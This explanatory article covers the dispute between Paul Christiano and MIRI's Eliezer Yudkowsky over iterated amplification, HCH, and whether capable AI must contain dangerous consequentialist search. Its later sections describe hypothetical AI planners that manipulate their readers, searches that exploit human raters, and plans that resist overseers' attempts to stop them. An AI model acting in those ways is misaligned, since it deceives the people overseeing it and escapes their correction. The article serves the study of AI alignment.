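# Does superhuman AI need goal-directed search? The dispute over iterated amplification

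## Iterated amplification and the meaning of "search"

Iterated amplification is a proposal for building very capable AI, developed by the researcher Paul Christiano in the second half of the 2010s. It answers a hard question by combining many small, human-like steps of thought, then trains a model to imitate the whole process. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, object that tasks difficult enough to matter require a powerful search somewhere in the system that selects plans by their consequences. They argue that this search is the dangerous part, even if every small step is harmless. Christiano thinks a system may be able to become more capable without any search that works against what its overseers want.

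### The amplification loop

Training a machine learning system requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can score a game of Go, and people can label photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works. Its example is the choice between two designs for a city's transit system. People may judge the designs badly, and evidence of how a transit system performs takes ten years to arrive. Developers could train on a convenient proxy, such as user-reported satisfaction, but a system that optimizes hard for a proxy may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

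The loop begins with a human, H, and a weak model, A[0]. H receives the transit question and splits it into smaller ones: which design is more useful, which costs less, what could go wrong with each. Copies of A[0] answer these. H reads the answers, decides how much weight each deserves and writes a reply. H and the copies together form a composite system, Amplify(H, A[0]), and putting it together is the amplification step. Distillation comes next. Training fits a new model, A[1], to give the composite's answers directly, without the human and without the splitting. H then works with copies of A[1], can manage somewhat harder questions with their help, and training turns those answers into A[2]. In general:

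A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Christiano and colleagues start from a model that answers at random. In the first round H gets no useful help, so A[1] learns to answer only the questions that H can answer alone. (Other accounts start A[0] as an imitation of H, which saves a round.) From then on the model's training target keeps improving, because the composite is always a little better than the model inside it. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from the composite.

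It would be impractical for a person to answer every training question, so the 2018 design runs four processes at the same time. A person works through a sample of questions, and the system records each decision. A second model learns to predict those decisions. This predictor then takes the person's place and works with copies of the main model to produce a large set of questions and answers. The main model trains on that set. The predictor only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which is easier than learning to solve the whole task.

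Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses "imitative amplification" for the version in which the model simply copies the composite's answers. OpenAI, where Christiano worked at the time, described the intended end product as a fully automated system that can solve highly composite tasks for which nobody had a direct training signal.

The loop most closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, a comparison Christiano made in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that suggests moves and a slower procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, that uses those suggestions to look ahead and pick better moves. Training then teaches the network to predict what the search would have picked. Tree search thus amplifies the network, training distills the result, and the cycle repeats. However,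 the rules of Go determine who won, while iterated amplification has no standard for a good answer except the one implicit in how H splits questions and combines replies.

### HCH and the size of the tree

Christiano described an idealized limit of the loop in January 2016 and reposted it in November 2018 in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In it, a person, Hugh, can consult a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who consults further copies, without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH"; Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym. In the notation of the loop, HCH is a model A for which A = Amplify(H, A), so another round of amplification would change nothing.

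A reader of the post, cousin_it, pointed out that an equation like this probably has many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer, any set of answers satisfies the equation. A tree of finite depth avoids this problem because the people at the bottom have no one to ask and must answer for themselves.

Finite trees also give a sense of scale. Let each person work for one day, and let each pass ten subquestions down, through six levels below the person at the top. The number of people is

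1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111.

That is 1,111,111 person-days, or about 3,000 years of work, though nobody in the tree works longer than a day. One more level would bring it to about 30,000 years. As Yudkowsky understood the proposal in 2018, it had a one-day limit because training needs a great many examples of a person's work, and month-long examples would cost too much.

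No one would have to hire these people. With perfect distillation, A[1] would match one person's day of work, A[2] eleven days, A[3] 111 days and A[7] the whole tree, while each training example would still take only one person's day and ten calls to the previous model. Distillation is not perfect, and Christiano and colleagues put "approximates" in scare quotes when they write that the final agent approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. It is also an open question whether the tree's 3,000 years of work equal 3,000 years of study by one scholar, who could build on everything learned along the way. People in the tree remember nothing from before that morning, and they can share what they understand only through questions and answers. The two sides disagree in large part about how much ability survives those conditions.

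### Search, consequentialist reasoning and pivotal acts

Search means generating or considering candidates and keeping those that score well on some criterion. Someone who has forgotten the code of a bicycle lock is searching when they try 000, 001, 002 and so on until it opens. The candidates are the thousand codes, and the criterion is whether the lock opens. Roughly, a search is strong when it finds good candidates that are very rare.

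Consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions or plans by their predicted results, as a commuter does when they expect snow and take the earlier train. (The ethical theory called consequentialism, about what makes actions right, is a separate matter.) A plain search picks the candidate x with the highest score s(x), while a consequentialist reasoner picks the action a with the highest value of u(f(a)), where f(a) is the predicted result of a and u scores that prediction. Trying lock codes requires no such prediction, but planning a military campaign or a business requires a great deal, including predicting how other people will respond. MIRI worries much more about strong search that uses these predictions than about search in general.

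A pivotal act is an action large enough to end the period in which someone else could build a catastrophic AI. Temporarily stopping one developer would not be enough. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that designs self-replicating microscopic machines to melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI systems run on. He has said that he does not intend anyone to do this. He uses the example to show the level of power he has in mind, which is roughly the level he thinks amplification would have to reach.

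According to the interviewers' summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, Christiano cares most about aligned systems that can compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI is more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. They therefore judge the proposal by different standards. A narrow system that could carry out one pivotal act would satisfy MIRI but might do little for Christiano's goal, and a broadly useful assistant that could never carry out such an act would not help solve MIRI's problem.

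### Where a search can sit

Asking whether a system contains search is not very useful without saying where. Search could occur in three places: the training process, the trained model itself, and the way calls to the model are combined.

Training is itself a search. It adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower its error. Each distillation step searches possible models for one whose answers are close to the composite's. Christiano and colleagues remark that if they had an external measure of quality for transit designs, they would not need a human to split the question up, and could let an AI search for whatever predictor worked best. Splitting the question provides a criterion when no external one is available. They also suspect that in many important applications developers would replace imitation with reward, learning a reward function from the composite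 and training the model to maximize it. That change matters a good deal for safety, because the model would no longer have to stay near the answers the composite would give. It could produce anything the composite would rate highly, including things that no person in the assembly would have thought of.

Search can also take place inside the trained model when it runs. A network might consider several candidate answers and keep the best by a criterion of its own. Both the search and the criterion would have developed because they helped lower the error in training, without a programmer writing them. According to the 2018 paper, the splitting of questions is discarded after training, and the procedure the model learns "will generally not mirror the structure used in training". The model may pick up shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage,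 since solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But it also makes the model harder to oversee, because a transcript in which every subquestion is harmless is weak evidence about what the distilled model does internally.

The remaining place to look for search is the assembly, and one of the paper's toy tasks has a small search there. The task is to find the first step on the shortest path between two points in a network. The procedure, in which a hand-written algorithm plays the part of H, gets one candidate step from the model and another either from the model or by picking a neighbouring point at random. It checks that both candidates are neighbours of the starting point and, if they are, queries the model about distances and returns the candidate closer to the destination. Each call answers one small question without searching, but the procedure as a whole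 generates two candidates and keeps the better one, which is a search by the definition above. Anyone who reads the procedure can see the criterion it uses.

The three places where search can happen are fairly easy to distinguish in AlphaGo Zero. Training searches for weights, and Monte Carlo tree search, which is ordinary program code wrapped around the network, searches for good moves. The network may also look ahead within its own layers, but reading the code for the other two searches doesn't show whether it does. The same is true of an amplified system. Showing that one of these places has no strong search doesn't help much if the search happens in another, and MIRI argues that hard enough work requires strong search in at least one of them.

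### The parties and their exchanges

Christiano and Yudkowsky had an early public debate about the scheme in a Facebook thread in 2017. In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote out his objections at length, warning that he might be misrepresenting the scheme, and later that year he published them with Christiano's replies. Christiano agreed that people who are individually well-meaning can, as a group, carry out an optimization that none of them wants, and that if this happens the scheme has failed. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he hoped to settle it with experiments. His paper with Shlegeris and Amodei came out in October 2018, with experiments on toy problems only.

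In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano said that debates with MIRI over why systems like today's should be so hard to align had not got much traction. He put the expected loss from failed alignment at about 10% of the future's value, called that "kind of a random number", and said anyone at MIRI would give a higher figure.

MIRI reopened the dispute in late 2021 with a series of written conversations. Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, began the series, with MIRI's Nate Soares moderating. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah and others joined later. They discussed much besides amplification, including how quickly AI would advance, but kept returning to whether a highly capable system has to be a strong consequentialist reasoner. In a separate post on 16 November 2021, *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (posting as evhub,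 2021), who was then at MIRI, argued for optimism about aligning systems built with existing methods. Yudkowsky and Ngo both took part in the long comment thread below it. The last log of the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), appeared a few months later. In a closing post, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah offered to answer readers' questions.

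## The argument that strong search must occur somewhere

MIRI's argument begins with the task and works back to whatever performs it. It is supposed to hold for amplification, for a single large neural network and for designs nobody has thought of yet. As a list of premises, it runs:

1. A pivotal act needs a plan whose parts fit together and lead to results that lie a long way off.
2. Such plans are extremely rare among possible plans.
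3. Finding one means selecting among candidates by their predicted consequences.
4. This is true of the whole system, whatever its parts are like.
5. By default, selection that strong also finds strategies that harm people.

If all five premises hold, any system that could carry out a pivotal act depends on strong search somewhere, and that search is dangerous unless someone has found a way to make it safe.

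Most of the support for these premises comes from Ngo and Yudkowsky's dialogues in September 2021. Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe anything in them as his "main" argument, because he spends his time on whatever the other person doubts. His claim is about what people are likely to build first with the methods they have. When Ngo's summary called the search process "so general", Yudkowsky wanted "by default" added, and he changed "it'll be very hard to" constrain the search to "I don't currently see how to". He said that with a textbook from the future, one could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

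The first premise depends on how large an act the world needs. Ngo suggested two that might be smaller. One was monitoring AI projects well enough for the United States and China to cooperate without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. The other was demonstrating the risk so convincingly that world leaders would hold AI development back. Yudkowsky answered that no politically feasible monitoring would be enough once the know-how had spread, and that arguments so compelling would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst thing to ask of an AI. They then set the politics aside. Someone who sides with Ngo here can accept the other four premises and still be fairly hopeful, since the systems that matter might never need such plans.

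### Far-sightedness in "the actual work"

In a November 2021 post, Hubinger, writing as evhub, relied on myopic agents, whose objective concerns only their present output. Yudkowsky asked in a comment what pivotal act such an agent would perform. If it designed a system of microscopic machines, the design would have to produce coherent effects in the physical world for hours and days. Yudkowsky wrote that the looking ahead is in "the actual work and actual problem being solved by the system", and that it makes no difference if the designer looks like a myopic version of HCH on the inside, just as it makes no difference that its transistors contain no tiny models of the future.

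Another commenter, TekhneMakre, read this as a kind of conservation law. If an AI's plans would succeed in bringing about specifically chosen, far-reaching consequences, then the AI must have reasoned about far-reaching consequences. So if a large assembly of short-sighted reasoners produces far-reaching plans, either the reasoners weren't really short-sighted, or together they make up a far-sighted reasoner and are merely the material it runs on. Yudkowsky quoted this passage and endorsed it.

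TekhneMakre also put the point to amplification directly. If each person in HCH thinks about distant results, then a model that imitates them is imitating far-sighted reasoning. If none of them does, someone has to explain how the far-sightedness gets in when their answers are combined. It isn't an explanation to say that the humans will somehow assemble short-sighted pieces into a far-sighted whole. (Yudkowsky's 2018 objection, that an assembly can run a program nobody in it understands, comes at the same difficulty from the side of the people in the tree.)

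Physics has a well-known argument of this kind. Nobody needs to check every gear of a perpetual motion machine to know that it won't work, and adding more gears only makes the mistake harder to find. Yudkowsky used this comparison in his discussion with Ngo, and the commenter dxu used it on Yudkowsky's behalf against Hubinger. But a physicist can check whether the energy adds up because energy has a unit and a way of measuring it, while far-sightedness as TekhneMakre describes it has neither.

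The endorsement also covers only part of what TekhneMakre wrote. Yudkowsky's quotation stopped before the sentence saying that, by default, reasoning about distant consequences aims at the wrong ones and requires "summoning a dangerous reasoner". Yudkowsky clearly believes something like this, but it is a separate claim and needs its own support. Hubinger, for example, accepted the law but denied that a model obeying it must have dangerous aims.

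In a chatroom conversation with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander after the 2021 series, Yudkowsky gave a rough test for whether a system reasons about consequences. A blender may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. It would be different if a blender spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into the place where the fruit was kept and blended the apples there, and did this in several different houses. Reaching the same result from many different starting points is improbable unless something is steering. By this test, Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo and its relatives were more consequentialist than people are most of the time, because tree search is such a large part of them, though only about a very narrow subject. He thought GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was much less consequentialist than a person, but he added that the training process that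 produced it is a larger system which contains it and is "sort of consequentialist".

Selection can therefore have happened in the past. When Ngo asked where the consequentialism is in a cat, Yudkowsky answered that it's hard to point to. Failing to catch a mouse slightly adjusts many parts of the cat's brain, and the next time a mouse appears, the cat looks up the adjusted patterns. None of those parts has to be searching at that moment. Evolution also did a great deal of selecting before the cat was born. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would find no consequentialism and wrongly conclude that the cat had none.

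The cat is good evidence for premise 4, but it also shows that the premise leaves largely open when the search happens. If an AI's abilities came out of training the way a cat's pounce comes out of past failures, then "somewhere" might mean the training run, and the finished model might do little searching of its own. Yudkowsky partly answered this in his remarks to Ngo about bureaucracy. People who don't trust an official to pursue a goal work out for themselves which actions lead to it, and write those actions into regulations. Because reality is complicated, a rule book as effective as a general reasoner would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". On an unfamiliar task the stored answers run out, and something has to work out new ones on the spot. How soon they run out depends on how much training can store, which neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo could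 say in 2021.

### Counting the plans

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by the forum writer Raemon, restates premises 2 and 3 almost without mentioning AI. It is a fictionalized version of a conversation between Raemon and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans fail, and most of those that might work involve gathering resources and adapting to obstacles. Most ways of doing that are bad for people. The list is also "exponentially huge", so nobody could read it all.

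A small example gives an idea of the size. Let a plan consist of 20 choices with 8 options each. Since 8 = 2^3, the number of plans is

8^20 = 2^60 = 1,152,921,504,606,846,976.

Suppose exactly one of 2^60 possible plans works. Each bit of selection halves the remaining candidates, so finding the working plan takes 60 bits. A computer that tested a billion plans a second would need more than 36 years to test them all. If about a million of the plans (2^20) worked, finding one would still take 40 bits.

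Measuring selection in bits makes the conservation law more precise. A system that reliably names a working plan can't be doing so by luck. At some point, something must have supplied 60 bits of selection between better and worse candidates, whether it was a program trying out plans, a training process, or a person who already knew the answer and typed it in. Splitting the system into small parts doesn't reduce the number of bits required.

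The count doesn't measure how hard the selection is. If each choice can be tested separately, as with a lock whose dials click at the right number, 20 × 8 = 160 tests are enough, though the result still embodies 60 bits, three for each choice. But if the choices interact so that no option looks better than another until the rest of the plan is in place, testing them one at a time gives no information, and something has to work out how they would behave together. Premise 1, the requirement that the parts of the plan fit together, is meant to rule out the easy case where choices can be tested separately. Premise 3 adds that options are selected by their *predicted consequences*. The arithmetic doesn't establish this either, but it's a reasonable addition for a task that nobody has done before, where there are no past successes to copy and a billion real attempts aren't feasible.

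The count also does not require an agent with aims of its own. A brute-force loop of a dozen lines of code could supply all 60 bits, given enough time. Wentworth himself points out that he has only listed plans and has said nothing about agents choosing them or acting on them. To get from selection to danger, he needs the further claim that harmful plans are common among the ones that work. The rest of the argument depends on this claim, which is premise 5.

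Suppose 1,024 of the 2^60 plans would cure the disease, and only one of those would do it without harming people. Selecting for a cure takes 50 bits. A search that stops there, with no reason to prefer one cure to another, returns a harmful plan 1,023 times out of 1,024. The last 10 bits have to come from a criterion sensitive to harm. Wentworth expects this criterion to be the hardest part to specify, because consequentialism takes few bits to specify and human values take a great many.

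The figure of 1,023 in 1,024 is invented, and Wentworth doesn't offer a real one. He couldn't have measured one, because nobody has a list of cancer cures to sample from. AI systems also don't sample plans evenly from everything that could be written down. A model trained on human writing starts with the kinds of plans people think of, and most human plans for curing cancer don't involve killing anyone. Starting there could already supply many of the bits that Wentworth worries about. It's less clear how well this advantage would last, because a search for plans that no human would have come up with has to move away from that starting point, and it may have to move further for harder tasks.

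### Red cars, blue cars and deep patterns

Ngo doubted premise 5 from the beginning. He thought it plausible that people could build AIs that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less inclined to pursue goals in it. A superhuman theorem-prover, for instance, might have no goals about the real world.

Yudkowsky replied that abilities overlap more than they appear to. A system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones is very hard to build, because whatever training finds for red cars will work for blue cars too. He thinks that designing nanomachines and outwitting people overlap in a similar way, though less visibly. A hard problem contains many subproblems. One set of patterns that works across all of them is easier to find than a separate solution to each, so most ways of searching will find it first. He calls these deep problem-solving patterns, in contrast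 to the many shallow, memorized patterns that he believed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, ran on.

His evidence is human history. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping flint handaxes and scheming against one another, not for nuclear engineering, yet their descendants built nuclear power plants with much the same brains.

That is a single case, and Ngo gave reasons it might mislead. The genome carries little information from one generation to the next, so each person has to relearn almost everything, which favours general learning. Our ancestors also spent their days surviving rather than solving maths problems. A network trained on scientific questions is under neither pressure. Yudkowsky accepted both facts but not Ngo's conclusion that there is a wide gap between human intelligence and the level at which an AI would decide to take over, or that useful alignment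 work could be done within that gap.

Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. He thought a shallow mind might be able to prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, through breadth of memory and depth of search alone. If someone could name a pivotal act that consisted entirely of producing a machine-checkable proof, he would want researchers to turn to it at once. Science worried him more, because a scientist forms hypotheses about the real world and has to plan experiments, searching for setups whose results depend on which hypothesis is true. Studying data that other people had collected would be safer than planning experiments but riskier than pure maths. So even on his account, the danger of strong search depends on the domain. A search through proofs can be very strong without containing any predictions about people, and it could not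 easily stumble on a way to deceive them.

### Plans, planners and oracles

An AI that only writes plans and leaves the acting to people, often called an oracle, might seem safer than one that acts itself. In the dialogue of 8 September, Ngo asked why a planner couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs, as the visual cortex is about the objects it recognizes. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path through time to some result, and a planner that didn't choose paths by where they lead would produce noise.

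He illustrated this with an imaginary time machine that malfunctions and emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. It has no thoughts, wishes or plans. But if machines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, any process good enough at finding outputs that lead to paperclips will find them. He said that "it is the search itself that is dangerous" when the search is strong enough.

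Ngo then described a planner that receives a goal and a description of a situation, possibly an imaginary one, and writes a plan that would work there. He thought this differed from an agent trying to achieve something in the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky conceded that the distinction made sense and that such a planner might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he worried that training on imaginary situations need not produce a system whose goals concern only those situations, and that a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imaginary case might do the same in the real one. He added that the dangerous system Ngo was trying to avoid was "one line of outer shell command away", because anyone could give the planner a description of the real world without changing anything else.

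That shows that the planner is *able* to find harmful strategies. Whether the plans it hands over are harmful depends on how it chooses them, so Yudkowsky asked Ngo what criterion it uses to select the plans that humans look at. If the criterion is human approval, a plan that fools its readers will score well, and if it's the final outcome, fooling them may help bring that outcome about. Ngo hoped that training could produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating whoever would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that the 1% would be lethal in a system able to design nanomachines. He also doubted that the system would separate the two kinds of thinking, since a search would handle both simply as factors that affect the result.

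Soares based the argument on the plan itself, summarizing Yudkowsky's view as being that the consequentialism "is in the plan, not the cognition". If a plan for starting a technology company made its owner rich nearly every time, no matter who followed it or what competitors did, it would have to contain instructions for noticing when things go wrong and getting back on course, perhaps including very good methods for finding a rival's psychological weak points. Such a plan would be alarming wherever it came from. Its steps also couldn't undo one another, as they would in a plan that traded five oranges for two apples and then traded the two apples back for four oranges. Soares compared such plans to lasers, in which all the light works together. Overseers can't tell from a plan's effectiveness what its target is. They also want the plan to correct for every disturbance except their own attempts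 to stop or redirect it, which is an odd exception to build into something whose whole value lies in staying on target.

A plan can be safe. Yudkowsky offered Ngo the example of a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The program is both harmless and useless because it took no work to find. The danger lies in how much a system has to understand about the world, and about navigating it, to come up with a plan.

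A reply under Raemon's post adds a practical problem for oracles. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and after each step the world can respond in 8 ways. A plan that covers every case in advance needs a tree with 8^20 endings, the same billion billion as before. Chess is already too big to handle like this. The workable alternative is to include a reasoner that reacts to what actually happens: "Reasoners are a way of compressing plans". According to the reply, an oracle faced with a hard enough task can do one of four things:

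- report that it found no plan;
- run out of time and memory;
- propose a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold;
- ask for fresh observations and suggest one action at a time, for reasons that people can't easily follow.

The first two outcomes are useless. In the others, the reasoner or the oracle itself has to be safe, and calling the system an oracle does nothing to make it safe. The same would apply to an amplified system that people consult again after every new observation. The argument in the reply has an acknowledged gap, since very fast trial and error might find a cancer cure with no live reasoner in the plan. The reply's claim is only that no known pivotal act looks that easy.

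People could still read the plans before using them, but Raemon worries that they may be unable to tell a friendly plan from an unfriendly one, and may have to go through an enormous number before reaching a good one. If one plan in a million were both effective and harmless, and a reviewer needed ten minutes for each, reviewing a million plans would take 57 years of eight-hour days without a day off. For review to be practical, the oracle's own criterion must first exclude nearly all the unsuitable plans, so review is a much better safeguard when that criterion is already close to right.

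### How far "by default" reaches

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion, Ngo questioned the reliance on a single abstraction, consequentialism. Yudkowsky had earlier written a good deal about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it. AI then advanced very far through larger networks and more computing power, without any such loop. Ngo suspected that consequentialism would also turn out to be a powerful idea that is right about the extreme case but a poor guide to the systems that come before it. Yudkowsky replied that his earlier argument hadn't been wrong about recursive self-improvement, but that something else had happened first. Ngo pointed out that the argument about consequentialism then needs another premise, that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said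 it was better to state such premises than to leave them implicit. He put the chance that such a surprise would save the world at below 10%, largely because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

According to Soares, the disagreement is over whether "non-scary cognition" could do enough to end the period of danger. The premises don't settle this, because they apply only once a task is hard enough and include no estimate of how hard that is. Ngo pointed out in a comment on Raemon's post that nearly the same words could be used to "prove" that beating a chess grandmaster requires a dangerous agent.

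MIRI has continued to make the argument in later writing. In "The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin" (2023), Rob Bensinger gives an extreme form of the plan-space version. He considers all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious piece of engineering, such as running fast emulations of human brains, and expects that one drawn at random would very probably kill everyone. Like Wentworth's list, this is a claim about random plans, and it doesn't establish how closely a trained system resembles a random draw.

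Later in 2023, Soares made a different argument, that being good at long-horizon tasks and "wanting" things are more or less the same fact, if wanting is a matter of behaviour. A system that keeps finding ways around new obstacles to reach the same result is acting as if it wants that result, whatever goes on inside it. This is close to the blender test, and Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar case for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Unlike the plan-space version, this argument can be checked against real systems. If he is right, AI that can handle longer tasks should also be more persistent in getting past obstacles. But persistence at an assigned task would not by itself show that the system had picked up a target of its own.

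## The objection that an assembly runs a program nobody in it understands

Yudkowsky's main objection in his exchange with Christiano was that the well-meaning people inside an amplification system might have no way of noticing a dangerous search running through their own work, and so might not be able to stop it. MIRI published the exchange, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong as Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). Christiano kept answering there in a long comment thread.

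### The Chinese Room in reverse

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols, follows the rules and passes out answers that a Chinese speaker would find good. He understands none of it, and Searle concluded that following rules for symbols isn't enough to produce understanding. In Yudkowsky's view, the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. If it does, the man has no influence over its answers. If someone used the room to order dinner, the rules would determine the order, regardless of what the man likes to eat.

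Yudkowsky argues that a tree of well-meaning people can still produce output that isn't well-meant, because an agent's good intentions apply to the things that the agent understands. He thinks a naive defence of amplification, which infers the tree's good intentions from those of its members, makes the same mistake as arguing that the Chinese room can't understand Chinese because nothing in it does. He describes good and moral people operating the parts of a Turing machine, a simple rule-following device that can in principle carry out any computation. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help much, because someone who is free to write a 1 where the rules call for a 0 still doesn't know which would make the result better.

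The problem can arise even with simple arithmetic. Suppose a thousand clerks each add two numbers and pass the total to the next desk. The totals might be doses of a medicine or points on the path of a missile, and a clerk who would refuse to work on missiles wouldn't know that there was anything to refuse.

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to say what an assembly would look like in practice, before training compressed it into a single model. Christiano described people who live for one day and route messages using other agents' phone numbers, and none of them has any idea of the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He reports that Christiano seemed to find the term amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

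Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives a mild example. An operator wants YouTube to earn more money, and one group of agents proposes increasing the number of views as a subgoal. Another group pursues that subgoal competently, without knowing what it is for, and triple-counts every view. The system optimizes for the wrong thing even though no agent meant any harm. The operator could discover this mistake by looking at the revenue, but Yudkowsky was worried about work that no one in the assembly can check.

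### The test case: inventing Hessian-free optimization

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that a system like Christiano's couldn't manage. Yudkowsky answered with a puzzle about smart agents who run for at most one day. They begin the day knowing little mathematics beyond arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it. He asked how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

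The ordinary way to lower a network's error in training is to find the slope of that error, meaning how much it would change if each weight moved slightly, and then take a small step downhill. This works badly when the error curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Take a toy network with only two weights, x and y, and let its error be

E = 50x² + ½y².

The slope is 100x in one direction and y in the other. If each step is 1/100 of the slope, x reaches its best value, zero, in the first step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. Steps more than twice as long would overshoot in x by a larger amount each time. But a method that also uses the two curvatures, 100 and 1, can divide each slope by its curvature and reach the bottom in one step.

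With more weights, the curvatures form a square table called the Hessian, which records how the slope in each direction changes with every weight. For a million weights it has a trillion entries, too many to work with. Hessian-free optimization avoids writing out the table by calculating only how the slope would change if the weights moved in one particular direction. A program can estimate this by comparing the slopes at two nearby points. The method repeats this calculation and uses the results to work out a good step. In *Training Deep and Recurrent Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, Martens and Sutskever (2012) class it with the approximate Newton methods, which treat the error near the current weights as if it were a quadratic bowl.

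Hessian-free optimization mattered when it was new. Martens, in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (2010), used it to train deep networks without the preliminary training stage that earlier work had relied on, and got better results on the same tasks. Sutskever recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast (episode *Ilya Sutskever*) that this was when he first realized deep neural networks were powerful. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the method had gone out of use by 2018.

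Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would convey it. Someone who has never studied calculus can get a feel for second derivatives from the acceleration of a car. A picture of slopes and bowls gives a rough idea of what Hessian-free optimization does, but nobody could design the method from that picture alone. Even if a good enough metaphor existed, Yudkowsky thought that a person without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. The agents therefore can't rely on someone finding a simple explanation.

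### Blind operation or failure

Suppose calculus takes a month to learn after algebra, and each agent works for only one day. Monday's agent gets as far as algebra, and Tuesday's copy starts from arithmetic again. Even if the assembly has a million members, none of them will ever understand calculus, so they must pass on something other than their own understanding.

The agents could pass on instructions that a reader can follow without knowing what they are for. Enough of these could add up to a program that does calculus and much more. But then the program does the inventing, and each agent acts as "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". The agents can't tell whether the program is using Hessian-free optimization for good or evil, because they don't understand the method or the thoughts that use it. If the agents instead do only what a person can grasp in a day,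 Yudkowsky sees no way for them to reach the invention at all. He understood the realistic version of the scheme to start with agents less intelligent than an average human, and he wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel.

The objection presents a dilemma in which the assembly is either capable but outside its members' control, or under their control but unable to do the work. The dilemma depends heavily on its members being short-lived. Yudkowsky conceded that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano would partly avoid the difficulty and could do nice things.

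Yudkowsky added a variant in which every agent understands its own job. A genetic algorithm is a search that keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of them, and discards those that score badly. A large enough assembly could run one in which the agents score each proposal by how much they approve of it. The search as a whole would then select for whatever makes the agents give high scores. He expected a search much smarter than the raters to "hack" them, since one-day humans with an IQ of 90 "are not secure systems".

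Honest raters aren't enough, as some invented figures show. Suppose one proposal in a billion is excellent, while one in a million is worthless but gets top marks because it happens to exploit a weakness in the raters' judgment. A search through ten million proposals will find about ten of these worthless ones and has only about a 1% chance of finding an excellent one. A larger search is more likely to find an excellent proposal, but the worthless ones that fool the raters still outnumber the excellent ones by a thousand to one. The raters would have to become harder to fool, and adding more raters doesn't achieve that if they all share the weakness.

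### What Christiano answered

Christiano wrote that his argument "isn't that 'a system made of aligned neurons is aligned'". He thought specific optimization pressures make a system unaligned, and he wanted to gain capability without introducing them. So the Chinese Room alone doesn't refute him. It shows that good intentions may fail to reach the output, but not that something else will steer the output towards harm. To show that, Yudkowsky needs the claim that the program in the first half of his dilemma is a strong search with the wrong criterion.

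In response to the variant with the genetic algorithm, Christiano conceded that if aligned agents carry out unaligned optimization, "we're back to square one". He hoped to settle the rest of the disagreement, about how far cognitive work can be broken into parts, by finding simple tasks on which his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differed and testing them. The toy experiments he ran with colleagues could not do this, because hand-written algorithms split up the tasks.

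He responded to the test case by saying that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. He would not try Hessian-free optimization itself, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought he could do things that looked even harder to him, but he didn't know whether Yudkowsky would agree. He also thought that people, even those with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. This expresses confidence but doesn't explain how the one-day agents would get past calculus. At the end of the exchange, he accepted that the difficulties Yudkowsky described were legitimate, but he didn't see why Yudkowsky thought they were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

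### Understanding that is spread over notes

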